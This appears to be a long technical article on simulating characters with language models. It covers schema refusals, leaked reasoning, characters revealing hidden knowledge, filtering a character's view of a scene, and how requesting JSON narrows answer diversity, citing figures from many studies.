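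A disclaimer breaks character when the character couldn't have made it. If the refund agent asks Marta when she bought the kettle, she could reply "Can't remember. March, maybe" but not "The scenario does not specify a date," even though both admit that the information is missing. The developer could instruct the model that Marta should say she can't remember any detail the prompt leaves out. This would replace a likely break of character with something an ordinary customer might say, although nobody seems to have measured how reliably it works.

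### Refusals inside and outside the schema

The Claude models often responded to Usman's required fields by not using the format. Haiku refused in all 40 trials and wrote a prose explanation of why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53. On the support tickets, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time, while Opus invented its own format:

```json
{"status": "insufficient_data", "reason": "..."}
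```

This is valid JSON, but it doesn't match the schema because it contains none of the required fields. Usman calls it a structured refusal and recommends training models to produce it, since a program could read the reason and respond to it. When the tickets did include a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly. The Claude models were therefore responding to the missing evidence rather than refusing everything.

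Size didn't predict which models would refuse. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, refused every required form about the posts. Sonnet usually filled the forms in, and Opus, the largest, usually refused.

An honest refusal can still be a problem for the developer, because a program that requires the schema treats it as a failure. Developers often handle failed outputs by asking again, which can make an invented answer more likely, since the program discards each refusal and accepts the first invention that fits the schema. Opus invented an answer in 13% of its trials with required fields. If each attempt were independent, a program that tried up to five times would receive an invented answer in about half of all cases ($1 - 0.87^5 \approx 0.50$). Developers who retry failed outputs should therefore save the rejected ones and read a sample of them.

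Enforcing the schema would prevent the prose refusals, but it's not clear what Haiku and Opus would write instead. They might invent a value, put a disclaimer in a string or stop in some other way. Usman used constrained decoding only with open models, so the honesty of the two Claude models may depend on being able to break the format.

An enforced schema can still leave the model one alternative to filling it in, such as OpenAI's separate "refusal" field. If the program streams the answer, the pieces of a refusal have their own label, so the program can recognise it before trying to read any other fields.

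That field is for safety refusals, however, and a missing purchase date isn't a safety problem. When input doesn't fit the schema, OpenAI advises developers to describe a suitable empty answer in the prompt, so the model has to express that kind of refusal inside the schema.

A fixed list can weaken safety refusals too. *When Choices Become Risks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that some models that refuse an open question will choose an answer from a fixed list that has no refusal option. Adding a refusal option reduced this for several models.

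A model's refusal damages the role more when it appears in Marta's message field than in a separate field, because the refund agent receives it as her words. But a refusal can also be part of the role. Marta could say "I'm not giving you my bank details" in character and within the schema, and a filter that removes every message containing a refusal would remove that one too.

### Notes written around an answer

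Models also write down their reasoning when the developer wants only an answer. Yao (2026) measured this in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* while testing models on computer-checked proofs. The prompt asked each model for a JSON list of code to fill the gaps in a program, but it didn't forbid other text. The models' built-in reasoning was off.

| Model | Share of output that was visible reasoning |
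|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 10.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% |

The notes were outside the JSON, so they didn't leak into a field, but they still caused problems. In 53.9% of its responses, Sonnet wrote more than one block of JSON, often a draft followed by a correction. Yao's program read only the first block, so it kept the draft instead of the correction.

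Yao left Claude Opus 4.7 out of the comparison because it did this on almost every call. In one response, it wrote about 960 lines of reasoning, ending with "Still stuck. OK submitting", and then gave its answer.

With an enforced schema, a model can't write notes before the opening brace or between fields. It might then leave them out or put them in a free-text field, but Yao's figures can't show which. The closest case is the forum post mentioned earlier about fragments of GPT-5.6's reasoning at the end of otherwise valid strings, but that appeared to be a fault in the service.

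Forbidding the notes only partly prevents them. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) asked 29 open-weight models for a final answer without any working. The answers were ordinary text rather than JSON. On each of two mathematics tests, an average of 43% of answers ran past 16 tokens. An LLM judge found reasoning in about two thirds of a sample of these long answers and in almost none of the short ones. Even when the prompt said not to show working "under any circumstances", the models gave long answers a third of the time.

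Stronger models do this too. With its reasoning mode off, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 76% of the mathematics questions. The judge read 80 of its long answers and found reasoning in all of them.

Writing out their working helped the models answer correctly, which may explain why the habit is so hard to suppress. On competition mathematics, the long answers were correct 38.0% of the time. When Ariel and colleagues cut the models off after 16 tokens on the same questions, the answers were correct 17.7% of the time. The models also wrote long answers more often on harder questions.

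Examples worked much better than prohibitions. When the prompt included five sample questions with only their final answers, the share of long answers on school mathematics fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Accuracy also fell, by 5.7 percentage points on average. For Marta, a few sample messages might work better than an instruction not to think aloud. The loss of accuracy would probably matter less, because complaining about a kettle takes little reasoning.

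### Notes written inside an answer

Giving a model a separate place to reason doesn't guarantee that its reasoning will stay there. *Leaky Thoughts*, a 2025 study of open models that reason before they answer, found reasoning in the final answer 5.55% of the time, with rates of 6.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 26.4% for the worst model. The study didn't use JSON, and its models are now old. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was booking a restaurant table and was asked about the user's age. It rightly refused to answer, but then started reasoning again in the answer itself and mentioned that the user was 41.

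The researchers found these cases by searching for phrases that often begin a model's reasoning, such as "Okay" and "I need to". *Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses a fuller definition that includes comments such as "let me think", changes of mind such as "wait, let me reconsider", and drafts that should have stayed hidden. These are reasonable signs of a leak in an assistant's answer, but characters also think aloud. Marta could easily say, "Hang on, let me think. It was forty, not thirty."

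The subject of a thought is a more useful test of whether it is in character. Marta can wonder how much she paid or whether to ring her daughter, but not whether her message is blunt enough, whether the schema requires a date, or what the system prompt requires. Those questions are about the model's task, and mentioning them breaks character even in a short, blunt sentence.

### Separate fields for thought and speech

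Many role-play systems give the model a place to plan. *Game Arena* (2026) has models play Werewolf, a game in which a few secret werewolves try to survive while the other players discuss whom to vote out. Each model returns JSON with a public field for its message, vote or other action and a private field for its reasoning, which the other players never see. According to *Game Arena*, this separation prevents a player's deliberation from accidentally revealing information.

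The program can hide whatever is in the private field, but the schema doesn't prevent a werewolf from writing "I have to protect my fellow werewolf" in the public one. There seems to be no published count of how often models write thoughts in a speech field in formats like this, so "ensures" is too strong.

The boundary is weaker in *ANIMASK*, where thoughts, speech and actions share one field. Zhang and colleagues had the models put thoughts, which the other characters couldn't see, in square brackets and actions in round ones. Anything without brackets was speech. If a model forgot the square brackets, a character's private thought would become speech. With separate fields, the model at least doesn't need to punctuate correctly.

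Some evidence suggests that models use private and public fields differently. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), trading agents could write private comments for their future selves and public comments for their competitors. In markets that allowed public comments, the private ones averaged 83.5 words and the public ones 40, and the private comment was longer in 94% of cases. However, a short public comment can still reveal information that should have stayed private.

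*SocialGym* (2026) gives the closest measured example of that mistake, though it concerns a game rather than an output format. In Chameleon, every player except one, the Chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player who knows the word gives a clue that should show the others they know it, without helping the Chameleon guess it. *SocialGym* found that five of the ten models it tested sometimes gave the secret word itself as their clue. Qwen3-1.7B did so in every game. In one game, the secret word was "sleet", and all four of its informed players gave "sleet" as their clue.

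GPT-5-mini made a subtler mistake. Its players gave good clues to "rugby", such as "scrum" and "lineout", but then one of them explained during the discussion that all the clues pointed to rugby. That reasoning belongs in a private field. Across all the games, a caught Chameleon guessed the word correctly 63% of the time when somebody had named it, and 15% of the time when nobody had.

A private field might have helped GPT-5-mini by giving it somewhere else to put that explanation. It would probably have helped Qwen3-1.7B less, which revealed the word when asked for a clue and seems not to have understood that the word was secret.

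## Characters that use knowledge they should not have

The Chameleon players gave away a word they were supposed to hide, but a character can also reveal something it was never supposed to know, as Marta did when she cited the shop's rule 7B. Marta has never seen the rule, but it may be in the input to the model that plays her. If one program runs both agents, it may keep a single record of the scene, including the shop's rules and the staff's private messages, and send all of it to whichever model writes the next line. That model then has to write for a character who saw or heard only part of the scene.

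Such a record might be in JSON, with labels for who can perceive what:

```json
{
  "event": "shop rule 7B",
  "content": "Staff may refund up to £50 without a manager",
  "visible_to_marta": false
}
```

This JSON is part of the model's input, whereas an output schema restricts what the model writes. Experiments with such records therefore show only whether structured labels in the input control what a model says. No software enforces the value `false`, and the model reads it as text, much as it reads the description of a field.

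### A scene and its twin

Psychologists use the term "curse of knowledge" for the difficulty of setting aside what you know when you reason about someone who knows less. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models have a similar problem when they play characters. The models received the scene as JSON and replied in ordinary text.

In one scene, the model plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented seaside community. Slightly shortened, the record reads:

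```json
{
  "character_id": "Mira Sen",
  "events": [{
    "actor": "Alex",
    "kind": "speech",
    "content": "The glove is in the church.",
    "audible_to_Mira Sen": false
  }]
}
```

A companion asked Mira what she had learned about the item and its location. Qwen3.5-9B, playing Mira, replied, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church". In a separate call, the same model read the same record and correctly answered that Mira had not heard Alex.

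A character might also name the right place by guessing, so Zhang gave every scene a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell, and Qwen's reply duly changed to a broom in the stairwell. Zhang's measure, net use, is the rate at which replies name their own scene's hidden object or place, minus the rate at which they name the twin's:

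$$D = P(\text{names own scene's fact}) - P(\text{names twin's fact})$$

A model that ignores the record and always guesses the church would name the scene's own fact in the glove scene and the twin's fact in the broom scene. Both rates would be 50%, so $D$ would be zero. Each of Qwen's two replies named its own scene's fact and not the twin's, so its $D$ is 100 percentage points.

A program scored the replies by searching them for 12 objects and 12 places, along with their synonyms. For 773 of 782 replies, human reviewers agreed with the program about whether the character had used the hidden fact.

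### Models that know the character doesn't know

In the larger of Zhang's two main experiments, someone speaks near a character. In some scenes, the speech is in Chinese, Japanese or Spanish, and the record doesn't list that language among those the character knows. In others, the speech is in English, but the record marks it as inaudible to the character. A companion then asks about the speech.

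Across 11 open-weight models with at most 40 billion parameters, net use was 66.7 percentage points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72.2 for speech it couldn't hear. No model scored below 45 in either condition. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3% of replies contained the hidden fact, so the models got it from the record.

Characters used the content even when the companion didn't ask for it. Net use was 81.7 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, and 52.7 when the companion only asked whether the character had caught it.

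Most models read the labels correctly. For the foreign speech, ten of the 11 gave the right answer about what the character could understand in at least 87% of scenes. Where a model got this right, net use was 68.4 points, slightly higher than across all scenes. Misreading explains more of the result for inaudible speech than for foreign speech, because Phi-4 recognised that the character couldn't hear it in only 34% of scenes, and Nemotron-3-Nano in only 54%.

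In one reply, a character claimed not to understand a conversation but still reported what it was about: "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying." The character then added that it was something about the parking lot.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found a similar gap when models answered questions about short stories. Llama-3.1-8B identified a character's state of mind 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two options, so random guesses would have scored about 50%. The model must have been making a consistent mistake, presumably predicting what a fully informed person would do. Reminding it of the character's state of mind raised its score to 63.2%, so it could often apply the knowledge when reminded.

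### Hidden actions, private messages and better models

Zhang's other main experiment added actions that the character couldn't see and messages addressed to someone else. The characters were newly invented, so the models couldn't have read about them. Net use was 74.7 points for unheard speech, 72.0 for private messages, 60.6 for hidden actions and 35.6 for speech in an unknown language.

The characters also acted on hidden facts. Four models had to choose which of two places their character would search. When Zhang changed the hidden fact from one place to the other, the share of characters searching the new place rose by 49 to 63 percentage points. A developer who reads only what a character says would miss this. A closed field listing the two places wouldn't prevent it.

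Newer proprietary models did much better on the tests with speech. The table shows their net use, in percentage points, when the companion asked what the speakers had said. It also includes one large open-weight model for comparison.

| Model | Language not on the character's list | Speech marked inaudible | Speech marked not understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
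| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 | 43.4 |

When the character could understand the speech, the six proprietary models repeated the relevant fact at least 99% of the time, so they were not simply refusing to pass on information.

These figures come from the lowest reasoning setting that each service allows. With high reasoning effort, Sonnet's figure fell from 26.0 to 3.0, and Sonnet still repeated everything the character was allowed to know. Reasoning helped the open-weight models much less. Across seven of them, it made no clear difference for foreign speech and lowered net use for unheard speech by 8.5 points. Nearly all of that drop came from Qwen3.8-27B, which fell from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash rose from 63 to 89 for foreign speech.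 In one case, its reasoning included the fact that the character didn't know the language, but its reply still gave the wallet's location.

### The same label in a different layout

Good results in one format may not carry over to another. Gemma-4-31B's net use of unheard speech was 51 points in the larger experiment but at most 4 in the one with newly added actions and messages. Both experiments used JSON and marked the speech as inaudible, but they differed in the system prompt, the character description, the layout of the scene record and the companion's question.

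Zhang started with the prompt that Gemma did well on and swapped in these four features from the other experiment, first one at a time and then together.

| Model | Starting prompt | One feature changed | All four changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 62 (record layout) | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 68 (character description) | 78 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 31 | 100 (question) | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 15 (character description) | 13 |
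| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 (layout or description) | 21 |

Changing only the layout of the record made Gemma go from never using the hidden speech to using it in most replies. On a new set of scenes, the same change raised its result from 0 to 96. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point even with all four features changed.

We don't know what in the layout caused this, because the swap replaced the format of the whole record and the feature that mattered most varied from model to model. But although the label still marked the speech as inaudible, its effect on Gemma depended almost entirely on how the surrounding data was arranged. A developer who reformats a scene record without changing any facts could therefore change what the characters reveal.

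### Why the secret comes out

Zhang suggests that the habit may come from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things the characters don't notice. A model trained on many such stories might continue a scene from the viewpoint of someone who sees everything in it.

To test this, Zhang asked the models to write the character's line as the scene's author instead of speaking as the character. Net use was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, compared with 82 and 87 in ordinary role-play. When the models wrote as a narrator, who is free to tell the reader everything, the figures were 95 and 97.

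The similar results for authors and characters fit Zhang's explanation, but they don't show that fiction is the cause. A competent novelist can know where the glove is and still write Mira as someone who doesn't. The models may instead have learned to answer questions with whatever relevant material is in their input. That would explain why they revealed the most when the companion asked directly what had been said.

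### Telling the model to ignore a fact, or leaving it out

A developer can tell the model not to use what the character doesn't know. Adding a rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered net use of forbidden knowledge by about 20 points, from above 80. The rule also made the models 9 points less likely to repeat facts the character was allowed to know.

A similar instruction in the system prompt roughly halved net use for Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B with foreign speech, but had no effect on Qwen3.5-9B. Adding examples lowered net use by 40 points in a test with four models. This resembles Ariel and colleagues' finding that examples suppress unwanted working better than prohibitions do.

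Another approach is to make the model work out the character's perspective before it replies. With Zhang's list-first prompt, the model lists what the character can perceive and understand, then answers from that list. This lowered net use by 65% on average. It worked very well for models that wrote accurate lists, such as Gemma-4-31B, but GLM-4.7-Flash included the hidden fact in 91% of its lists for foreign speech. A developer could request the list in a separate output field, like the role field that Shekkizhar and colleagues used, but the agent could still fill it in wrongly.

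The remaining option is to leave the fact out of the model's input. In what Zhang calls a character view, the program keeps the events the character can fully perceive and replaces every other event with what the character could still observe, if anything. If Alex hides a glove where Mira can't see the details, her record says only that Alex appears to put something away. If she can't hear Alex at all, her record contains no event. Given that empty record, the same Qwen model that had revealed the glove replied that the team hadn't shared its latest findings.

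Zhang compared these methods on six open-weight models. The table averages the results over unheard speech, foreign speech, hidden actions and private messages.

| Method | Net use of hidden facts | Replies that use permitted facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full record with a label on each event | 48 points | 89% |
| Full record, label and a written rule | 31 points | 96% |
| The model filters the record itself | 19 points | 73% |
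| The program removes hidden events | 0 points | 87% |
| The program supplies a character view | 0 points | 87% |

When the models did the filtering, they often removed too much. Qwen3.8-27B reduced one event to "Casey says something in Japanese" even when the character understood Japanese, so the character could no longer report what Casey had said.

Removing whole events causes a smaller problem of the same kind. In a separate test with four models, when the program had removed an event, characters mentioned the part they could have observed, such as Alex sending a message, in 32% of replies. With a character view, they mentioned it in every reply.

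The character view reduced net use of hidden facts to zero across all 11 open-weight models, and those facts no longer affected where characters searched. A model that never receives the glove's location can only guess it. Labeling a fact as hidden still leaves the model to decide whether to use it, so a label can fail when the layout or the question changes. Marta's developer should therefore remove rule 7B from her record instead of marking it as invisible to her.

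### What filtering requires

A program can filter correctly only if it has information on what each character can perceive. A game that already tracks who is in each room may have most of this information, but for a novel somebody has to work it out. Zhang's scenes were short, each contained one hidden fact, and their access labels were correct by design.

*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested filtering on eight novels with GPT-5-mini. A language model extracted more than 12,000 facts and recorded which characters could know each one, and the researchers checked the results against the books. The characters then answered multiple-choice questions, each with an option to say they didn't know.

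| Labels on the facts | Correct answers to questions the character could answer | Correct refusals of questions it couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 68.1% | 81.2% |
| Ignored | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| Random | 30.5% | 77.2% |

With random labels, the characters still refused most of the questions they should have refused, but they also lost access to much of what they should have known. Counting only improper revelations would have made the random labels look nearly as effective as the accurate ones.

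Tang and colleagues' full system used only 7.4% more tokens and took only 11.6% longer per reply than a single-pass version. They also had to build and check the labels, but only once for each book.

Filtering can also make a conversation harder for the agents. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) found that models did better in social simulations when they could see everyone's information than when each agent had only its own. A drop in performance after filtering may therefore mean the simulation has become more realistic.

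Some characters need to know a secret that they mustn't reveal, so filtering it out can't help. A Chameleon player can't give a clue to a word it has never seen, and Marta can't negotiate sensibly without knowing the lowest refund she will accept. Games often have some roles that need the secret and others that don't. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one agent narrated a story while another acted as a player. The program withheld hidden facts and future plot steps from the player, but a narrator may need such facts to run the story.

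### Facts the model already knows

Removing a fact from the input doesn't remove it from the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. A model playing a medieval queen was still trained on text about smartphones, even if the scene record never mentions them.

In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use knowledge their characters should not have, using 40 historical, modern and fictional characters. They asked each model whether its character knew of something from outside the character's time or world. In separate runs, they asked factual questions about the same things, with an option to decline.

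| Model | Said the character wouldn't know | Declined the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |

In 519 cases involving people or things from outside the character's world, GPT-5.5 recognised that the character would not know the answer but still chose the factually correct one. Han and colleagues then asked it related questions while it played the person or character that the facts were about, and it answered correctly in 510 of those cases, so most of the original answers were probably not lucky guesses. The quiz format may exaggerate the problem, because a multiple-choice question encourages a factually correct answer more strongly than a conversation does.

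Telling a model to forget everything after a certain date works better when a question asks directly about a later fact than when that fact affects the answer indirectly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) reports a success rate of about 82.5% for direct questions and 19.2% for indirect ones. As an example of the indirect kind, a model pretending that it is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

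Those averages come from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, which are now old. Two models that reasoned before answering did much better on the indirect questions, with success rates of about 48% to 72%. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) also reports that recall-based prompts helped most with these questions.

Remembering a later fact doesn't always change an agent's behavior as expected. *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested agents on predicting which of two companies would grow faster, using only documents from before a set date. When asked directly, a Qwen model recalled the companies' later revenue to within 5% in 49% of attempts, and a DeepSeek model did so in 84%.

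Ye expected that revealing the companies' names would lead each model to investigate the company whose future it recalled better. Neither model did, and DeepSeek investigated that company less. Invented names didn't reliably hide the companies' identities either. From anonymised excerpts, Qwen still identified 66% of the companies and DeepSeek identified 79%.

### Conduct from the wrong stage of a story

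A model can avoid using knowledge its character lacks and still make the character behave like an earlier or later version of itself. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could play a character at a particular point in a novel. In one scenario, a former bully asks Harry Potter for help ten years later. Harry should refuse if the model is playing him as he is early in the series, hesitate if it is playing him from the middle, and agree if it is playing him from towards the end.

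Six models received different kinds of background, all cut off at the relevant chapter. The most useful was a character arc, a description of how the character's values or relationships had changed up to that point. It raised scores by 2.2 to 8.4 points out of 100 over each model's best alternative, which always used passages retrieved from the book. The advantage was larger in situations the novel never described.

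The comparison somewhat favours the arcs, because the same automated process produced both the arcs and the reference answers that an LLM judge used for scoring. It also measured behaviour rather than knowledge. Every kind of background stopped at the relevant chapter, so the results don't show how much harm including later chapters would have done.

Song and colleagues also tested whether the arc's structure alone was enough. They kept its format but filled it with another character's arc from the same novel. Qwen3-32B and a model trained for the task did no better with this than with only the character's name and the chapter. For Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a short note naming what was changing and the character's current stage worked almost as well as the full arc, with about one fortieth of the text. For Marta, a line such as "refused twice, losing patience" might do more than a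 detailed template that describes another character's temper.

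## How asking for JSON changes the answers a model gives

Changing the layout of a scene record changed how often Gemma-4-31B revealed hidden speech, although the facts in the record stayed the same. The format requested for the answer can matter too, because a request for JSON is part of the model's input and can change the content of the answer. Developers tend to assume that JSON affects only how the answer is presented.

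In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave 44 models 31 prompts that each had many good answers. Thirty asked for an example of something, such as "Name a tree", and one said only "Pick a word." Each prompt had a chat version, which ended with "Reply with one word only.", and a JSON version, which ended with a request for JSON in the form `{"word": "<your answer>"}`. Each model answered each version four times, with no system prompt and nothing enforcing the format.

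Even in chat, the models gave the same answers surprisingly often. Oak made up 94% of the trees they named, and when they could pick any English word, they picked "serendipity" 41% of the time. When Parikh asked for JSON, they picked "serendipity" 64% of the time, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

### Measuring how unusual an answer is

Parikh's measure, answer-choice surprisal, is high when few other models give the same answer. To score an answer $a$, Parikh pools the answers that all the other models gave to the same question in the same format. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, a companion study, gives the formula:

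$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{c + 1}{N + V}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers in the pool, $c$ is how many of them are $a$, and $V$ is the number of different answers, including any that only the scored model gave. Adding one to $c$ keeps the score finite when nobody else gave the answer. The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the answer is half as common.

In a hypothetical example, 31 other models each name a cheese four times, which gives $N = 124$ answers. Those answers include $V = 4$ different cheeses, so $N + V = 128$.

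| Cheese | Others' answers in chat | Surprisal in chat | Others' answers in JSON | Surprisal in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheddar | 63 | 1 bit | 111 | 0.2 bits |
| Gouda | 31 | 2 bits | 7 | 4 bits |
| Brie | 15 | 3 bits | 3 | 5 bits |
| Feta | 15 | 3 bits | 3 | 5 bits |

If a model switches from gouda to cheddar, its score falls from 2 bits to 0.2, but if it answers gouda in both formats, its score rises from 2 bits to 4. The second case seems to have happened to Llama 4 Maverick, which had the largest rise of any model in JSON, 0.56 bits, even though it changed its answers less than most models did.

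Across the 44 models, average surprisal fell from 1.80 bits in chat to 1.58 in JSON. These values correspond to answers that make up about 29% and 33% of the pool, so the average change was modest. It was much larger for some models that gave unusual answers in chat. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32, while Claude Sonnet 5, whose answers were already conventional, fell by only 0.05. Six models changed by more than chance could easily explain, and all six gave more conventional answers in JSON.

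Extreme scores tend to move towards the average when measured again, but Parikh estimates that this would account for only 0.05 of DeepSeek's 1.31-bit fall.

JSON mostly strengthened existing favourites. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories, and the other three had weak favourites in chat. For example, the most common insect was ant in chat, with 43% of answers, and butterfly in JSON, with 60%.

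### Preferences that depend on the format

Some models also have stable preferences of their own, such as Claude Fable 5's habit of naming gouda when most models name cheddar. Parikh found 144 such preferences in the chat answers and retested each with 20 answers in chat and 20 in JSON. The answers differed significantly between the formats in 76 cases, or 53%. Most of these shifts were towards the answer other models gave.

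JSON also produced preferences that were absent in chat:

| Model | Question | Answer | Share in chat | Share in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Name a color | cerulean | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Name an occupation | carpenter | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Name a fruit | mango | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Name a fruit | mango | 100% | 0% |

Terra switched to apple every time. Most models name blue, but Fable named cerulean. JSON therefore doesn't make every answer blander, and a developer can't predict from a model's chat answers which preferences it will show in JSON.

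If a developer wanted a varied crowd of simulated customers and had Fable choose their occupations with Parikh's JSON prompt, about nine in ten would be carpenters. It would be safer to have a program draw occupations at random from a long list and put them in the role descriptions.

### Why JSON and XML, but not YAML?

Parikh repeated the test with answers in square brackets and in three other plain-text data formats, XML, YAML and CSV. The averages below include only models that followed the requested format at least 90% of the time.

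| Requested format | Change in average surprisal from chat | Share of "serendipity" for "Pick a word" |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | −0.22 bits | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 bits | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 bits | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 bits | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 bits | 41% |

The drops for YAML and CSV could be due to chance, but the increase for brackets probably isn't. All four data formats used the field name "word", so that name can't explain why only two of them, JSON and XML, had a clear effect.

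Companies train models to answer in JSON and XML when they call software tools, whereas models mostly just read YAML and CSV. Parikh therefore suspects that tool training teaches models to give more conventional answers in JSON and XML. But "serendipity" became more common in all four formats, most of all in YAML. Models may also have learned from ordinary data files that fields usually hold conventional values. Parikh thinks both causes contribute and tool training matters more, but acknowledges that testing models from the outside can't fully separate them.

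Requesting JSON lowered surprisal much more than enforcing the schema did. On the 36 models whose providers could enforce a schema, average surprisal was 1.79 bits in chat, 1.56 when Parikh requested JSON and 1.53 when the provider also enforced the schema. Enforcement had almost nothing to block, because the "word" field accepted any string and nearly all the models already wrote valid JSON.

If the effect appears without a mask, it must come from how the model learned to respond to the request. *The One-Word Census* shows that training can strongly affect a model's word choices. Parikh tested saved versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from different stages of training, all without a data format. Average surprisal was 5.88 bits before the model learned from example conversations and 2.44 afterwards, and later stages lowered it only to 2.15. Part of the first drop came from learning to answer questions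 at all. The early version never picked "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, but the next version picked it 14% of the time. Running the same versions in JSON would show at which stage the difference between formats appears.

### How a format becomes attached to a habit

Training can unintentionally teach a model to associate a habit with a format. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied Tülu 3, a model with public training data. Some of that data taught the model to extract information from documents. The prompts used phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:" and asked for short answers such as "YES" or "No".

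Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in this style without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often giving a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, the comparison model, barely changed. They changed the style of the questions, not the answers, so this isn't direct evidence about JSON, but a similar tendency could explain Parikh's results.

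Research on accuracy also finds that requesting a format usually matters more than enforcing it with a mask. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) reports that, in six open-weight models, requesting a format lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format.

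One of those three models, GPT-5.4-nano, is an exception in how it responds to enforcement. It solved 88.9% of a set of competition mathematics problems in free text and did about as well with enforced JSON. With enforced XML, it solved only 29.5% on one version of the prompt, often writing placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick suspect that its training for structured output focused on JSON. Enforcing a format that a model hasn't learned to use can apparently make its answers much less accurate.

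*The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo) also suggests that training matters. Across 11 models, constrained decoding often helped base models but often made instruction-trained models worse at generating text.

Chat formatting also affects a model's answers, so it isn't a neutral baseline. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave the most varied answers when the prompt contained only the task. Even a minimal layout with user and assistant labels made the answers less varied. Parikh therefore compared two formats, each with its own learned effects on the answers.

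### Questions with a right answer

Formats seem to matter less when a question has one right answer. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks in ordinary text, JSON, XML and YAML. With JSON, raw accuracy fell from 99.2% to 96.5% on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, rose from 25% to 33% on questions about running computer systems, and barely changed on grade-school mathematics.

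Yuan and colleagues varied the format and the instructions one at a time to find out which differences in the answers the format had caused. For each change, they tested whether the answers differed by more than chance would explain. They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 cases.

Those 48 cases are 24 pairs of a task and a format, each judged at two thresholds of statistical significance. Two pairs showed an effect of the format at the 5% threshold and three at the 10% threshold, while chance alone would produce about 1.2 and 2.4. The study therefore gives little reason to think that these formats affected GPT-4o's accuracy. It doesn't rule out an effect, because even the eight-point rise on the computer-systems questions wasn't statistically significant.

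Small models were more sensitive, with effects in 7 of 24 cases. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, was consistently resilient. Yuan and colleagues varied the persona in the system prompt but scored only whether the answers were correct.

These findings are compatible with Parikh's. When a model gives the right answer most of the probability, a small shift caused by the format won't displace it, but the same shift can change which answer is most likely when several are about equally good. Marta's prompt says that the kettle cost £40, so JSON probably won't change the price she gives. But the prompt leaves open how she complains, what she compares the kettle to and whether she mentions her grandchildren, so JSON could change those.

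### Would JSON flatten a character?

JSON might therefore make Marta sound more like the other simulated customers. This is a conjecture, because Parikh assigned no roles, used only one wording for each format and collected only one-word answers. A full description of Marta gives a model far more information than "Name a tree" does, and it may easily affect the answers more than the format does.

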